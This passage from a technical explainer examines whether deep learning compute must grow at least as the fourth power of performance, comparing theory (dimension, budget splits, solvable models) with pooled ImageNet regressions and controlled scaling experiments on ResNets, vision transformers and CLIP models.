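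The formula did not match the measurements for language. The loss of GPT-type models falls as model size grows, with an exponent of about 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The true gap may be larger, because their method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates larger values. They suggest several possible causes, including the structure of the model, special structure in the text, and an overly simple theory.

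Bahri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of data. The exponent followed 4/d closely for student networks that imitated a teacher network, but Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship as "less clear" on standard image sets. Grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories changed the classifiers' performance but had no visible effect on the exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect on it. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the images and much less on how people sort them into classes.

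### Whether dimension limits the exponent

These theories explain why exponents differ between datasets, but they do not set a maximum exponent, which a lower bound on compute would require. Sharma and Kaplan describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent. Typical functions should match it, and simpler ones can exceed it, as in the experiment with two separate functions. The GPT-2 mismatch is consistent with this bound, since 0.076 is larger than 4/90 (about 0.044).

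Under the formula, error can also fall faster than the fourth-power argument allows. When d is 2, an MSE proportional to n^(−4/d) falls as 1/n², so the RMSE falls as 1/n. This does not conflict with the argument about weighing an object, because the theory assumes noiseless labels. Sharma and Kaplan's student networks came close to this situation, although they varied the model size N instead of the amount of data. For the function with three inputs, the cross-entropy loss fell as about N^(−1.2).

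With noisy labels, error falls more slowly, at Stone's rate. For a twice-differentiable function in 8 dimensions, the MSE falls as n^(−1/3) at Stone's rate and as n^(−1/2) under the noise-free formula, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, p is 6 with noise and 4 without.

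## How compute grows with data and model size

These compute exponents all assume that a network's parameters grow in proportion to its training data, so that compute grows as n². This n² is the other square in the fourth-power argument. The assumption is about how developers size and train networks, and it combines three quantities that can grow at different rates.

### Operations, examples and epochs

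Thompson and colleagues calculate the compute of a training run from the operations in one pass through the network, the number of such passes in an epoch, and the number of epochs. An epoch is one run through the whole dataset, so it contains one network pass per example. They do this separately for pretraining, training and fine-tuning, and add the results. For a single stage,

C = (operations per example) × (examples) × (epochs)

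Compute grows as n² if the operations per example grow in proportion to n and the number of epochs stays the same.

Operations per example are proportional to the number of parameters only while the network's design stays the same. A language model performs about six operations per parameter for each token. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, apply the same small set of parameters at every position in the image. ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million parameters but performs about 4 billion multiplications for a single prediction, or 160 per parameter. A higher ratio increases compute but doesn't change the exponent if the ratio stays constant as the network grows. However, developers of image classifiers often increase image resolution along with network size, which adds operations without adding parameters. Mixture-of-experts language models send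 each token through only some of their parameters, so they can grow without a proportional increase in operations.

The number of epochs also varies. Developers of large language models usually train on each text about once, while developers of image classifiers often train on each image a hundred times or more. If larger datasets need more epochs, compute grows faster than n². *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems through Multiple Passes* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) proves that for hard linear regression problems, the best number of epochs increases with the number of examples. Thompson and colleagues cite this paper for a different point, the regularising effect of early stopping.

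### Whether parameters must outnumber examples

Matching n arbitrary numbers exactly takes about n adjustable values, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. A network that has to reproduce all n training labels, including the wrong ones, therefore needs about n parameters. It may need far fewer if it only has to predict well on new data.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason to use even more than n. They consider functions that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise level, which means that the functions have partly memorised the noise. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n examples with d input dimensions, a function of this kind with N parameters must have, up to constants and logarithms,

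L ≥ √(n·d/N)

With N = n, L is at least about √d. Keeping L constant takes about n·d parameters, d times as many as plain memorisation needs.

The proof assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry holds for many high-dimensional distributions, including the Gaussian, and means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that a given function matches n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with N parameters can represent roughly e^N distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if N is at least about nd/L².

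Bubeck and Sellke call applying their theory to real data highly speculative, because nobody knows the effective dimension of images. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they estimate that a robust classifier, one that small changes to an image cannot fool, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, which implies an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. Existing robustly trained networks had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published effective dimension of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters.

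If d stays constant, this law makes N grow in proportion to n, as the n² premise requires. But it applies only to fitting noise smoothly, and a network can predict accurately without fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could avoid the conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Thompson and colleagues also credit early stopping with making overparameterised networks work. The law depends on its assumption about the inputs too. Without that assumption, a number of parameters of order n may be enough for smooth fitting, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). The restriction to squared error matters less, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses.

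Large language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) conclude that the practical setting for deep learning has parameters and data growing together, and is not the overparameterised setting.

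Compute can still grow as n² in these models. If developers keep 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the data n doubles the number of parameters N and quadruples the compute. Quadratic growth therefore depends on how fast N should grow with n, not on which is larger.

### The best split of a compute budget

The best growth rate depends on how error responds to each resource. Suppose that the excess error is the sum of two power laws, leaving out constants, and that compute is the number of examples times the number of parameters:

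E = n^(−a) + N^(−b)

C = n·N

The first term is the error due to limited data, and the second is the error due to limited model size. With a fixed C, more data means a smaller model. If the data term is much larger than the size term, moving compute from parameters to examples lowers the total, and the reverse holds if the size term is larger. The error is therefore close to its minimum when the two terms are equal:

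1. Setting n^(−a) equal to N^(−b) gives N = n^(a/b).
2. Compute is then n·N = n^((a+b)/b), so n = C^(b/(a+b)).
3. The error is about n^(−a), which equals C^(−ab/(a+b)).

The best attainable β is ab/(a+b). The cost power is simpler:

p = 1/a + 1/b

Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as many examples and 2^(1/b) times as many parameters, and compute grows by the product of the two.

| Data exponent a | Size exponent b | N grows as | Best β | Cost power p |
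|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | n² | 1/6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | n | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | √n | 1/3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | n | 1/2 | 2 |

The fourth power is the special case a = b = 1/2. The 1/√n rate fixes only a, so for the exponent to be at least 4, error must also fall no faster than 1/√N as networks grow. Thompson and colleagues do not argue for this condition on N, and instead derive the growth in N from overparameterisation.

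Choosing the model size well lowers p even in Stone's problem of learning a smooth function from noisy labels. Dividing the input space into cubes achieves the best rate with about n^(d/(2s+d)) cubes, which is fewer than the number of examples. If compute is the number of cubes times the number of examples, p for RMSE is 2 + 2d/s, compared with 4 + 2d/s when the model grows in proportion to the data. For a twice-differentiable function of ten inputs, p falls from 14 to 12. With one input, it falls from 5 to 3, below the fourth-power limit. A real program could use even less compute, because each example affects only its own cube.

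The two-term formula is an assumption. It omits the variance, a third term in textbook statistics that usually grows with N because a larger model can fit more noise.

### Models with exact solutions

Researchers have checked the formula in models simple enough to solve mathematically. Most of these are linear regressions like those of Bahri and colleagues, which learn a very long list of patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. The k-th pattern has a strength proportional to k^(−λ) and accounts for a share of the target proportional to k^(−τ), where λ and τ are usually greater than 1. A model that has learned the first k patterns has an excess MSE of about k^(−(τ−1)), the combined share of the patterns it has not learned. Because these results use MSE, the fourth-power limit on RMSE corresponds here to a β of 1/2.

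Maloney and colleagues study the case τ = λ. They pass the data through random features, which are fixed random transformations, and train only the weights that combine them. With the best regularisation, the loss is proportional to (1/N + 1/n)^(λ−1) as long as the number of patterns is much larger than N and n. Each new example reveals one more pattern, and representing it takes one more parameter, so the best split is N = n. Counting compute as N × n gives β = (λ−1)/2. The calculation assumes that training finds the best weights exactly, however long this takes, which Maloney and colleagues describe as effectively a regime of "infinite" compute.

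*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds training time. Gradient descent learns strong patterns first and reaches the k-th one after about k^λ steps. The loss after t steps therefore scales as t^(−(τ−1)/λ) when training time is the limit. When model size is the limit, it scales as N^(−(τ−1)), except on very easy tasks. If each step takes a fixed amount of compute per parameter, these exponents give β = (τ−1)/(1+λ), and the number of steps grows faster than the number of parameters.

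These two results differ because of the number of passes over the data. With λ = 2, a thousand parameters and a thousand examples are enough to learn the first thousand patterns, but gradient descent takes about a million steps to do so. At one example per step, this means a thousand passes over the same data or one pass over a million fresh examples. The n² premise leaves out this growth in the number of passes.

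Bordelon and colleagues also measured the two exponents for an image classifier that separates animate from inanimate objects. They found λ of about 2.0 and τ of about 1.15, which gives a β of 0.05. This β matched the behaviour of a linearised version of the network, but ordinary training, which also changes the network's features, gave a substantially better exponent.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for noisy labels and a single pass over the data. For τ = λ, the excess MSE is of order

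N^(−(λ−1)) + n^(−(λ−1)/λ)

apart from logarithms. The best split has C^(1/(λ+1)) parameters and C^(λ/(λ+1)) examples, and β is (λ−1)/(λ+1). With λ = 2 and a budget of 10^18, for example, the model should have about a million parameters and a trillion examples. In simulations with λ = 2, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for size and 0.49 for data, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

In the proof, the formula holds despite the variance because a single pass of gradient descent barely changes the weights of weak patterns, so only about n^(1/λ) patterns can pick up noise, however many parameters the model has. Lin and colleagues suggest that language models follow two-term laws for the same reason, since developers train them for one or a few passes. They note that another group needed a more complicated formula for language models trained for up to seven passes.

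These lower bounds apply to one training method on typical problems, not to all learning. Even so, β reaches 1/2 at λ = 3 and exceeds it for larger λ, where RMSE falls faster than the limit from the fourth-power argument, even though the labels are noisy and the model grows with its data.

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two-term formula can fail when labels have no noise and training again makes one pass over the data. The loss then has two further terms. One comes from the random choice of examples at each step, and the other arises because random features spread a small part of the strong patterns over many directions that are slow to learn. The paper divides the possible problems into four phases according to which terms limit progress, and the two-term formula gives the right exponent in only part of one phase.

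For λ = 1.4 and τ = 3.8, the formula gives a β of 0.82, but the correct value is 0.64. This case belongs to a phase in which the best number of parameters is √C and β is 1 − 1/(2λ), which always exceeds 1/2. Their simulations support the theory. In one case where it gives an exponent of 0.643, they measured 0.648. But they warn that the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach with a day of computing on one high-end processor. An exponent fitted to small training runs could therefore be one that has not yet settled.

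*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) studies a network with one hidden layer instead of a linear regression. The labels come from a similar network of infinite width, and the learner makes ideal use of its data. The paper proves that the excess cross-entropy is at most of order 1/N + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is the case a = b = 1, so β is 1/2 and parameters and examples each grow roughly as √C. Excess cross-entropy behaves like MSE, so the result matches compute growing as the fourth power of 1/RMSE. Because the result is an upper bound on error, a learner may do better.

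Jeon and Van Roy's experiments, with up to about 150,000 examples, agree with equal growth in parameters and examples at large budgets. They contrast this with an older bound by the statistician Andrew Barron, which calls for C^(1/3) parameters and C^(2/3) examples. Under that bound, squared error falls as C^(−1/3), so p = 6 for RMSE. Bounds for similar networks can therefore lead to different powers of compute.

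| Analysis | Best β for MSE | Parameters grow as | RMSE beats the fourth power when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney and colleagues (exact solution, cost of solving ignored) | (λ−1)/2 | C^(1/2) | λ > 2 |
| Bordelon and colleagues (limited by time and size) | (τ−1)/(1+λ) | C^(1/(1+λ)) | 2τ > λ + 3 |
| Lin and colleagues (noisy labels, one pass, τ = λ) | (λ−1)/(λ+1) | C^(1/(λ+1)) | λ > 3 |
| Paquette and colleagues (no label noise, one pass, τ > 2λ) | 1 − 1/(2λ) | C^(1/2) | always |
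| Jeon and Van Roy (guarantee for an ideal learner) | at least 1/2 | about C^(1/2) | not settled by the bound |

Theorists disagree about how much these exponents vary in practice. In the linear models, they depend on the data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) adopts the framework of Lin and colleagues and also treats the exponents as dependent on the data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, whatever the details of their data and architecture. They predict that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, its depth and the cube root of training time.

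The number of parameters in a transformer, the standard language-model design, is proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If depth and width grow together, the loss falls as N^(−1/3), so a and b are both 1/3, β is 1/6, and p, measured by the loss itself, is 6. Liu and Gore conclude that near-term improvements will come mainly from the coefficients, which do depend on data and architecture. Their work is a position paper, and the exponents fitted to language models vary.

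### Gradient queries and fast matrix multiplication

Results about particular training methods can't establish a minimum amount of compute for every method. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general bound that resembles the fourth-power limit. It applies to any method that minimises an unknown smooth function using noisy estimates of its gradient, or slope, such as those computed from training examples. In the worst case, such a method needs at least on the order of ε^(−4) estimates to find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε.

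The fourth power in this bound is unrelated to the one in the compute argument. Here ε is the size of the gradient, not the test error, and a small gradient does not guarantee a low error because the gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum. The bound also counts gradient estimates, each of which takes more operations in a larger network. Its worst-case functions are much harder to optimize than many real ones. For a simple bowl-shaped function, on the order of ε^(−2) estimates are enough.

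Parameters times examples is not a true minimum for compute either. A dense layer with w inputs and w outputs has w² parameters, and passing a batch of w examples through it means multiplying two w-by-w matrices. The ordinary method takes about w³ multiplications, or one per parameter per example, but faster methods exist. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. By that result, the product takes about w^2.25 operations for large w, and no fewer.

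This changes the fourth-power calculation as follows:

1. The cost per example is w^(9/4)/w, or w^(5/4).
2. The layer has N = w² parameters, so the cost per example grows as N^(5/8) instead of N.
3. If N grows in proportion to n, compute grows as n^(13/8) instead of n².
4. If n grows as the square of performance, p is 2 × 13/8, or 3.25.

The backward pass consists of matrix products of the same shape, so it needs less compute too. By 2020, mathematicians already knew of matrix multiplication methods with an exponent of about 2.37, which give a p of about 3.37. The fourth power was therefore not a strict minimum even when Thompson and colleagues proposed it.

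The saving requires batches at least as large as the layers are wide, and it applies to networks that grow in width. Adding layers of the same width does not reduce the operations per parameter. The saving is also only theoretical so far, because methods with such low exponents have had so much overhead that they save operations only on matrices far bigger than those in real networks.

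## What ImageNet papers show when pooled

To compare practice with the theoretical minimum exponent of 4, Thompson and colleagues collected papers with enough detail to work out both a model's error and its compute, and measured how one changed with the other. For ImageNet, they found an exponent of about 9 in 2020 and about 12 in 2022, when they used more papers and a different measure of compute. According to Synced (2020), Thompson began the study after hearing large companies describe models that were overflowing their computing resources.

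### Collecting the papers

The researchers searched arXiv, an open archive of research papers, for the names of particular tasks and benchmarks. They read each paper by hand and recorded the model's error, number of parameters, operations per pass, training epochs, hardware and training time. They checked the scores against websites where authors post their results, and took processor speeds from manufacturers or public sources such as Wikipedia.

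They included only benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so that error rates would be precise. This ruled out generative language models, which Kaplan and colleagues had studied.

Few papers contained enough information to estimate compute. The 2022 revision began with 1,527 papers describing 785 models. Thompson and colleagues could estimate compute from the hardware for 114 of these models and from the number of operations for 91, with only 11 models in both groups. For CIFAR-10, they found 94 models but could estimate the compute of just one.

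ImageNet had the best data, with 208 models from 309 papers, but only 80 models had a usable operation count. These 80 may not be typical, because authors have more reason to publish the count when their model is efficient.

### Two measures of compute

The first measure, network operations, counts the arithmetic the network performs. In the revision, it covers the whole training run, including any pretraining and fine-tuning. Thompson and colleagues also include the compute that some developers use to search automatically for a good network design. Some researchers object because such a search reduces the compute needed to run the finished model.

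In 2020, network operations meant the operations in a single pass through the network. If a paper gave only the number of parameters, the researchers estimated the operations using a line fitted to models where they knew both. This measure doesn't include the number of training images or epochs. The ninth power therefore describes how compute per image grew with performance, while the fourth-power limit applies to the whole training run.

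The other measure, hardware burden, is the number of processors multiplied by their rated speed and running time. For example, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card is rated at 10,609 billion operations per second, so eight of them running for ten days count as 7.3 × 10^19 operations. Programs rarely reach a processor's rated speed, so hardware burden usually overstates the arithmetic performed, by an amount that depends on the software.

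Either way, compute grew enormously. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, trained on two graphics processors for five to six days. In 2020, Meta Pseudo Labels trained on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 11 days. That is about 2,000 times as many processor-days, without adjusting for differences in processor speed.

### The fitted line

The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of performance and compute:

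log(1/error) = α + β·log(compute)

Both versions used ordinary least squares to estimate the slope, which is the scaling exponent β.

| | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models in the regression | 51 | 80 |
| Compute measure | operations in one pass | operations in the whole training run |
| Slope of log error against log compute | −0.11 | −0.082 |
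| Cost power p | about 9 | about 12 |
| 95% interval for p | 7 to 13.9 | 10.6 to 14.1 |
| Halving the error multiplies compute by | about 500 | about 4,400 |
| Variance in log error explained | 43% | 71% |

The revision gives p as 12.1 in a table and 12.5 in the text, because the text rounds the slope to −0.08 and 1/0.08 is 12.5. With these values, halving the error takes about 4,400 or 5,800 times the compute. This difference is small compared with the 95% interval, which runs from about 1,500 to 17,500 times.

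The data points scatter widely around both lines. In the revision, a typical model's error is about 12% above or below the line, so where the line gives 20%, the model might have 18% or 22%. Because the line is flat, a 12% difference in error corresponds to a fourfold difference in compute. In 2020, the typical deviation was about 26%, corresponding to an eightfold difference in compute.

The estimate of p depends on how the regression treats this scatter. Thompson and colleagues predicted error from compute, which treats all the scatter as variation in error. Predicting compute from error treats it all as variation in compute and gives a smaller p, equal to the original multiplied by the share of variance explained. This is about 8.6 for the 2022 data and about 3.9 for the 2020 data. If both quantities contain random variation, the true p normally lies between the two estimates. The 95%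 intervals do not account for the choice of regression, so the 2020 data were weaker evidence of a gap between practice and the fourth power than the interval of 7 to 13.9 suggests. The 2022 data show a clear gap with either regression.

### Checks on the ImageNet result

Thompson and colleagues repeated the 2022 analysis in several ways:

| Regression | Models | Cost power p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
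| Main result | 80 | 12.1 | 10.6 to 14.1 |
| With a time trend | 80 | 15.5 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Most efficient 10% of models | 80 | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.5 |
| Hardware burden | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 12.3 |

Later models used more compute and also had better training methods, so the main regression's estimate for compute includes the gains from both. The time trend separates them by adding year as a second variable. For models from the same year, ten times the compute lowers error by 14%, compared with 17% in the main regression. For models with the same compute, error falls by about 5% with each later year.

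Three years of better algorithms therefore reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute needed to reach a given error fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Other researchers have estimated this rate from controlled comparisons rather than a time trend.

Accounting for better algorithms raises p from 12.1 to 15.5. Improvements that came from better methods are no longer attributed to compute, so the same gain requires more of it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has not relieved the growing demand for compute. In the 2020 data, the same check left the slope unchanged at −0.11.

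They also tested an exponential curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed 3.3 percentage points of error. They preferred the power law because it explains 71% of the variance, compared with 62% for the exponential. The comparison is only a rough guide, because one figure describes variation in the error and the other variation in its logarithm.

Another possible problem is that a line through the middle of the data describes average models, whereas a theoretical limit concerns the best ones. Thompson and colleagues therefore used quantile regression to fit a line along the lower edge of the data, with about 10% of the 80 models below it. This gave a p of 11.9, almost the same as the main result. But only about eight models lie below the line, so a few papers largely determine its position.

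The hardware-burden result depends partly on the network-operations data. Only 36 ImageNet models had usable hardware data, so for most of the others the researchers converted network operations into hardware burden, using a line fitted to models with both measures. About two-thirds of the 104 hardware-burden values are therefore converted operation counts, which partly explains why 10.8 and 12.1 are similar. In 2020, when the hardware regression had only 13 ImageNet models, p was about 14.

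### Other benchmarks

The researchers repeated the hardware analysis on benchmarks for other tasks, treating one minus the score as the error:

- MS COCO tests whether a model can find and label objects in photographs.
- SQuAD 1.1 consists of questions about Wikipedia articles.
- CoNLL 2003 tests whether a model can pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text.
- WMT 2014 tests translation, here from English to French.

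| Benchmark | Models, 2020 | p, 2020 | Models, 2022 | p, 2022 | 95% interval, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 33 | about 50 | 20 | 16.0 | 13.0 to 21.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 16 | 7.7 | 12 | 10.5 | 8.3 to 14.3 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 13 | about 50 | 12 | 37.2 | 20.4 to 200 |
| WMT 2014 | 13 | about 50 | – | no estimate | – |

All of these estimates are above 4, but they are unstable. The estimate for MS COCO fell from about 50 to 16 in two years. The later regression had fewer models, and seven of its 20 compute values came from the conversion line for ImageNet. In 2020 the researchers measured performance on SQuAD with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, but in 2022 they counted only exact matches. This change raised the lowest error in their data from 4.6% to 9.4%. They gave no estimate for translation in 2022 because the models' compute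 varied too little.

The very high values of p may reflect the benchmarks more than deep learning itself. At p = 37, halving the error on CoNLL 2003 would take more than 100 billion times the compute. An error floor can make the fitted line this flat. Thompson and colleagues call the CoNLL result preliminary because compute explains only 43% of the variance.

SQuAD probably has an error floor too. People match a reference answer exactly only about 82% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best model in the 2022 data, and the model's remaining mistakes probably include reasonable answers worded differently. Translation scores measure overlap with human translations, and even a human translator may not get a perfect score, so one minus the score is not an error rate in the ordinary sense.

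### How the ninth power reached the public

The 2020 estimate became widely known through *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article by Thompson and colleagues that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published online on 24 September 2021. They wrote that computing requirements "have scaled with at least the ninth power" of performance, so halving the error would take more than 500 times the compute.

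"At least" fits the theoretical limit better than the measured ninth power, which was an estimate with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.9. The data therefore did not rule out an eighth power. At the low end of the interval, p = 7, halving the error takes 128 times the compute.

The article also compares AlexNet with NASNet-A, a 2018 model that had half the error but used more than 1,000 times as much compute. On its own, this comparison implies a p of about 10, close to the regression result. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in compute, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

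In November 2021, AI researchers including Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University discussed the argument in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021). The following month, the software news site InfoQ (2021) repeated the fourth-power limit, the ninth-power result and the factor of 500. Thompson and colleagues posted the revision, with its p of 12, on 27 July 2022, ten months after the magazine article.

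### What 5% error would cost

Both versions of the paper extend the fitted lines to error rates that no model had reached, and convert the compute into money and carbon emissions:

| ImageNet projection (power law) | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error at the time | 11.5% | 9% |
| Compute at that error, from the fitted line | 10^23 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Compute for 5% error | 10^28 operations | 10^26 operations |
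| Cost of 5% error | $10^11 | $10^9 |
| Carbon dioxide for 5% error | 10^10 pounds | 10^8 pounds |
| Compute for 1% error | 10^37 operations | 10^33 operations |
| Cost of 1% error | $10^20 | $10^16 |

The projected cost of 5% error fell from $100 billion to $1 billion in two years. The price per operation was about the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the projected amount of compute. The revised line starts from a lower error at the same compute and is steeper, with a p of 10.8 instead of about 14.

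These exponents come from the regressions on hardware burden. The magazine article therefore uses two different exponents. Its factor of 500 for halving the error comes from p = 9, while its estimate of $100 billion to reach 5% error comes from p of about 14. With p = 9, the estimated cost of reaching 5% error would have been about $2 billion.

The 2020 projection was also very uncertain because it relied on 13 models. The reported fit is consistent with any p from about 8 to 50, so reducing the error from 11.5% to 5% would take anywhere from 800 to about 10^18 times the compute. In the revision, the interval for going from 9% to 5% is much narrower, from about 270 to 1,400 times the compute, with a central estimate of 567.

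The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. In the revision, reaching 5% error takes 10^30 operations on the exponential curve and 10^26 on the power law. For 1% error, the figures are 10^92 and 10^33.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these prices, which they gave to show the size of the challenge. They wrote that researchers would either find more efficient methods or abandon the problem, in which case progress would languish. A chart in the magazine article extrapolates the recent fall in error and reaches 5% in 2025. According to its caption, training such a model would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

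Error on ImageNet did not fall to 5% by 2025. The best model on the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), updated in May 2026, is Google's CoCa, with a top-1 error of 9.0%. CoCa dates from 2022 and was already the best model in the revised paper. If error had kept falling as fast as it did between the two versions of the paper, it would have been about 5.5% by May 2026.

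On the revised line, reaching 9% error would take about 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. The operation count is an estimate from the regression, not a count of the operations used to train CoCa. The 2020 line would have predicted about 30 times as much compute for the same error, so its projections were already too high for the first step towards 5%.

The lack of progress since 2022 fits the warning that researchers might abandon the problem, but high compute costs are not the only possible explanation. Codesota (2026) describes ImageNet top-1 accuracy as saturated, and Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, notes that the benchmark's limitations are well documented. If wrong or ambiguous labels account for much of the remaining 9%, no amount of compute would reduce the error to 5%. Developers may also have had little reason to spend a billion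 dollars on a benchmark that no longer separates the best models clearly. The projected cost of 5% error therefore remains untested.

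## Experiments that scale a single method

Researchers can also measure β by training one kind of network at many sizes on different amounts of data, keeping the rest of the method as constant as they can. Error then changes because of size, data and compute, whereas a pooled regression also reflects differences between research groups, years and training methods. For images, most of these experiments give p between about 4 and 8, compared with about 12 for the pooled ImageNet papers. For language, estimates range from about 6 to 19, depending mainly on whether the researchers subtract an error floor.

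### ResNets on parts of ImageNet

Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on random subsets of ImageNet with between one and 800 images per class. They varied the depth from 10 to 200 layers and also varied the width, which gave networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters. For each subset, they looked for the network that did best on held-out images. They removed weight regularisation because it might have reduced the networks' capacity to fit their data.

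Above about 25 images per class, error fell as a power of the number of images, but the exponent depended on how error was measured. The exponent was 0.309 for top-1 error, 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.488 for top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the recorded label is not among the model's five best guesses.

The size of the best network grew as n^0.573, much more slowly than the fourth-power argument assumes. If compute is proportional to parameters times images and the number of epochs stays constant, it grows as n^1.573. Dividing the data exponents by 1.573 gives β:

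| Measure of error | Data exponent | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 0.309 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Top-5 error | 0.488 | 0.31 | 3.2 |

The same networks are therefore above the limit of 4 by one measure and below it by another. The power law also covers only a 32-fold range of data (about 230-fold in compute), so a curve with a slowly changing slope could look much the same.

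Hestness and colleagues ran similar experiments on other tasks, using about 50 years of processor time in total. The data exponent was about 0.30 for speech recognition, 0.128 for translation and 0.066 for predicting the next word. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the error but left the exponent almost unchanged. For example, two very different designs for word prediction had exponents within about 1% of each other. Among the methods of 2017, the exponent seems to have depended much more on the task than on the network.

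### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained these models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. Training took from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days on Google's AI chips. Most of the images came from a private Google collection with noisy, partly automatic labels.

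To measure error on ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues either fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet or froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its output, using only ten ImageNet images per class. They then looked at the runs with the lowest error for their compute. Over more than two orders of magnitude, these runs lay on a straight line on log-log axes, but the line bent at both ends. They therefore used a formula with two extra constants:

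E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here b is the scaling exponent and c is the error floor. The constant d accounts for models with almost no compute, which still get some answers right by always guessing the most common class.

The bend is visible in the results tables. The next table shows four of the best runs on the largest dataset, scored with the ten-image classifier. Compute is operations per image times the number of images processed.

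| Step between models | Compute multiplied by | Error | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million to 303 million parameters | 94 | 49.9% to 23.2% | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| 303 million to 1.0 billion | 13 | 23.2% to 16.7% | 0.13 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 billion to 1.8 billion | 7.5 | 16.7% to 15.1% | 0.05 | 20 |

From the first model to the last, β averages 0.13 and p is 7.6. If the error floor were 12%, β for the error above it would be 0.27 and p would be 3.6. Whether p is above or below 4 for these four models therefore depends on the floor.

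More compute helped only when model size and data grew together. A network with 303 million parameters could not get below about 27% error on 30 million images, however long it trained, but it reached 19% on larger datasets. The smallest networks gained nothing from extra data. A 5.5-million-parameter network had to train on nearly 100 times as many images as the 303-million one to reach the same error, so training a small network for longer was a poor use of compute. Zhai and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold beyond the scale they studied or for other kinds of network.

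### Image-text models

CLIP models learn to match images with their captions. To classify an ImageNet picture, a CLIP model compares it with a short description of each of the 1,000 classes and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labels.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models on 3 billion to 34 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats. They fitted a straight line on log-log axes to the best models, with no floor on error. They used this line to predict that doubling the training of one large model, from 34 billion to 68 billion pairs, would raise its accuracy by 1.76 percentage points to 79.73%. Error would fall from 22.0% to 20.3%, which implies a β of about 0.12 and a p of about 8.

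Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, repeated the experiment with many more small runs. They combined 15 model sizes with 11 amounts of data, from 1.28 million to 3 billion image-caption pairs. They also trained MaMMUT models, which learn to write captions as well as match them to images. They tuned the training settings for each run and avoided showing the models the same pairs more than about three times. The study took about 2.3 million processor-hours.

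The fits for CLIP and MaMMUT use the same kind of formula as Zhai and colleagues. On the main dataset, CLIP's error above a floor of 11.1% fell with a β of 0.227, and MaMMUT's error above a floor of 7.6% fell with a β of 0.233. The corresponding values of p, 4.4 and 4.3, are only slightly above the theoretical limit.

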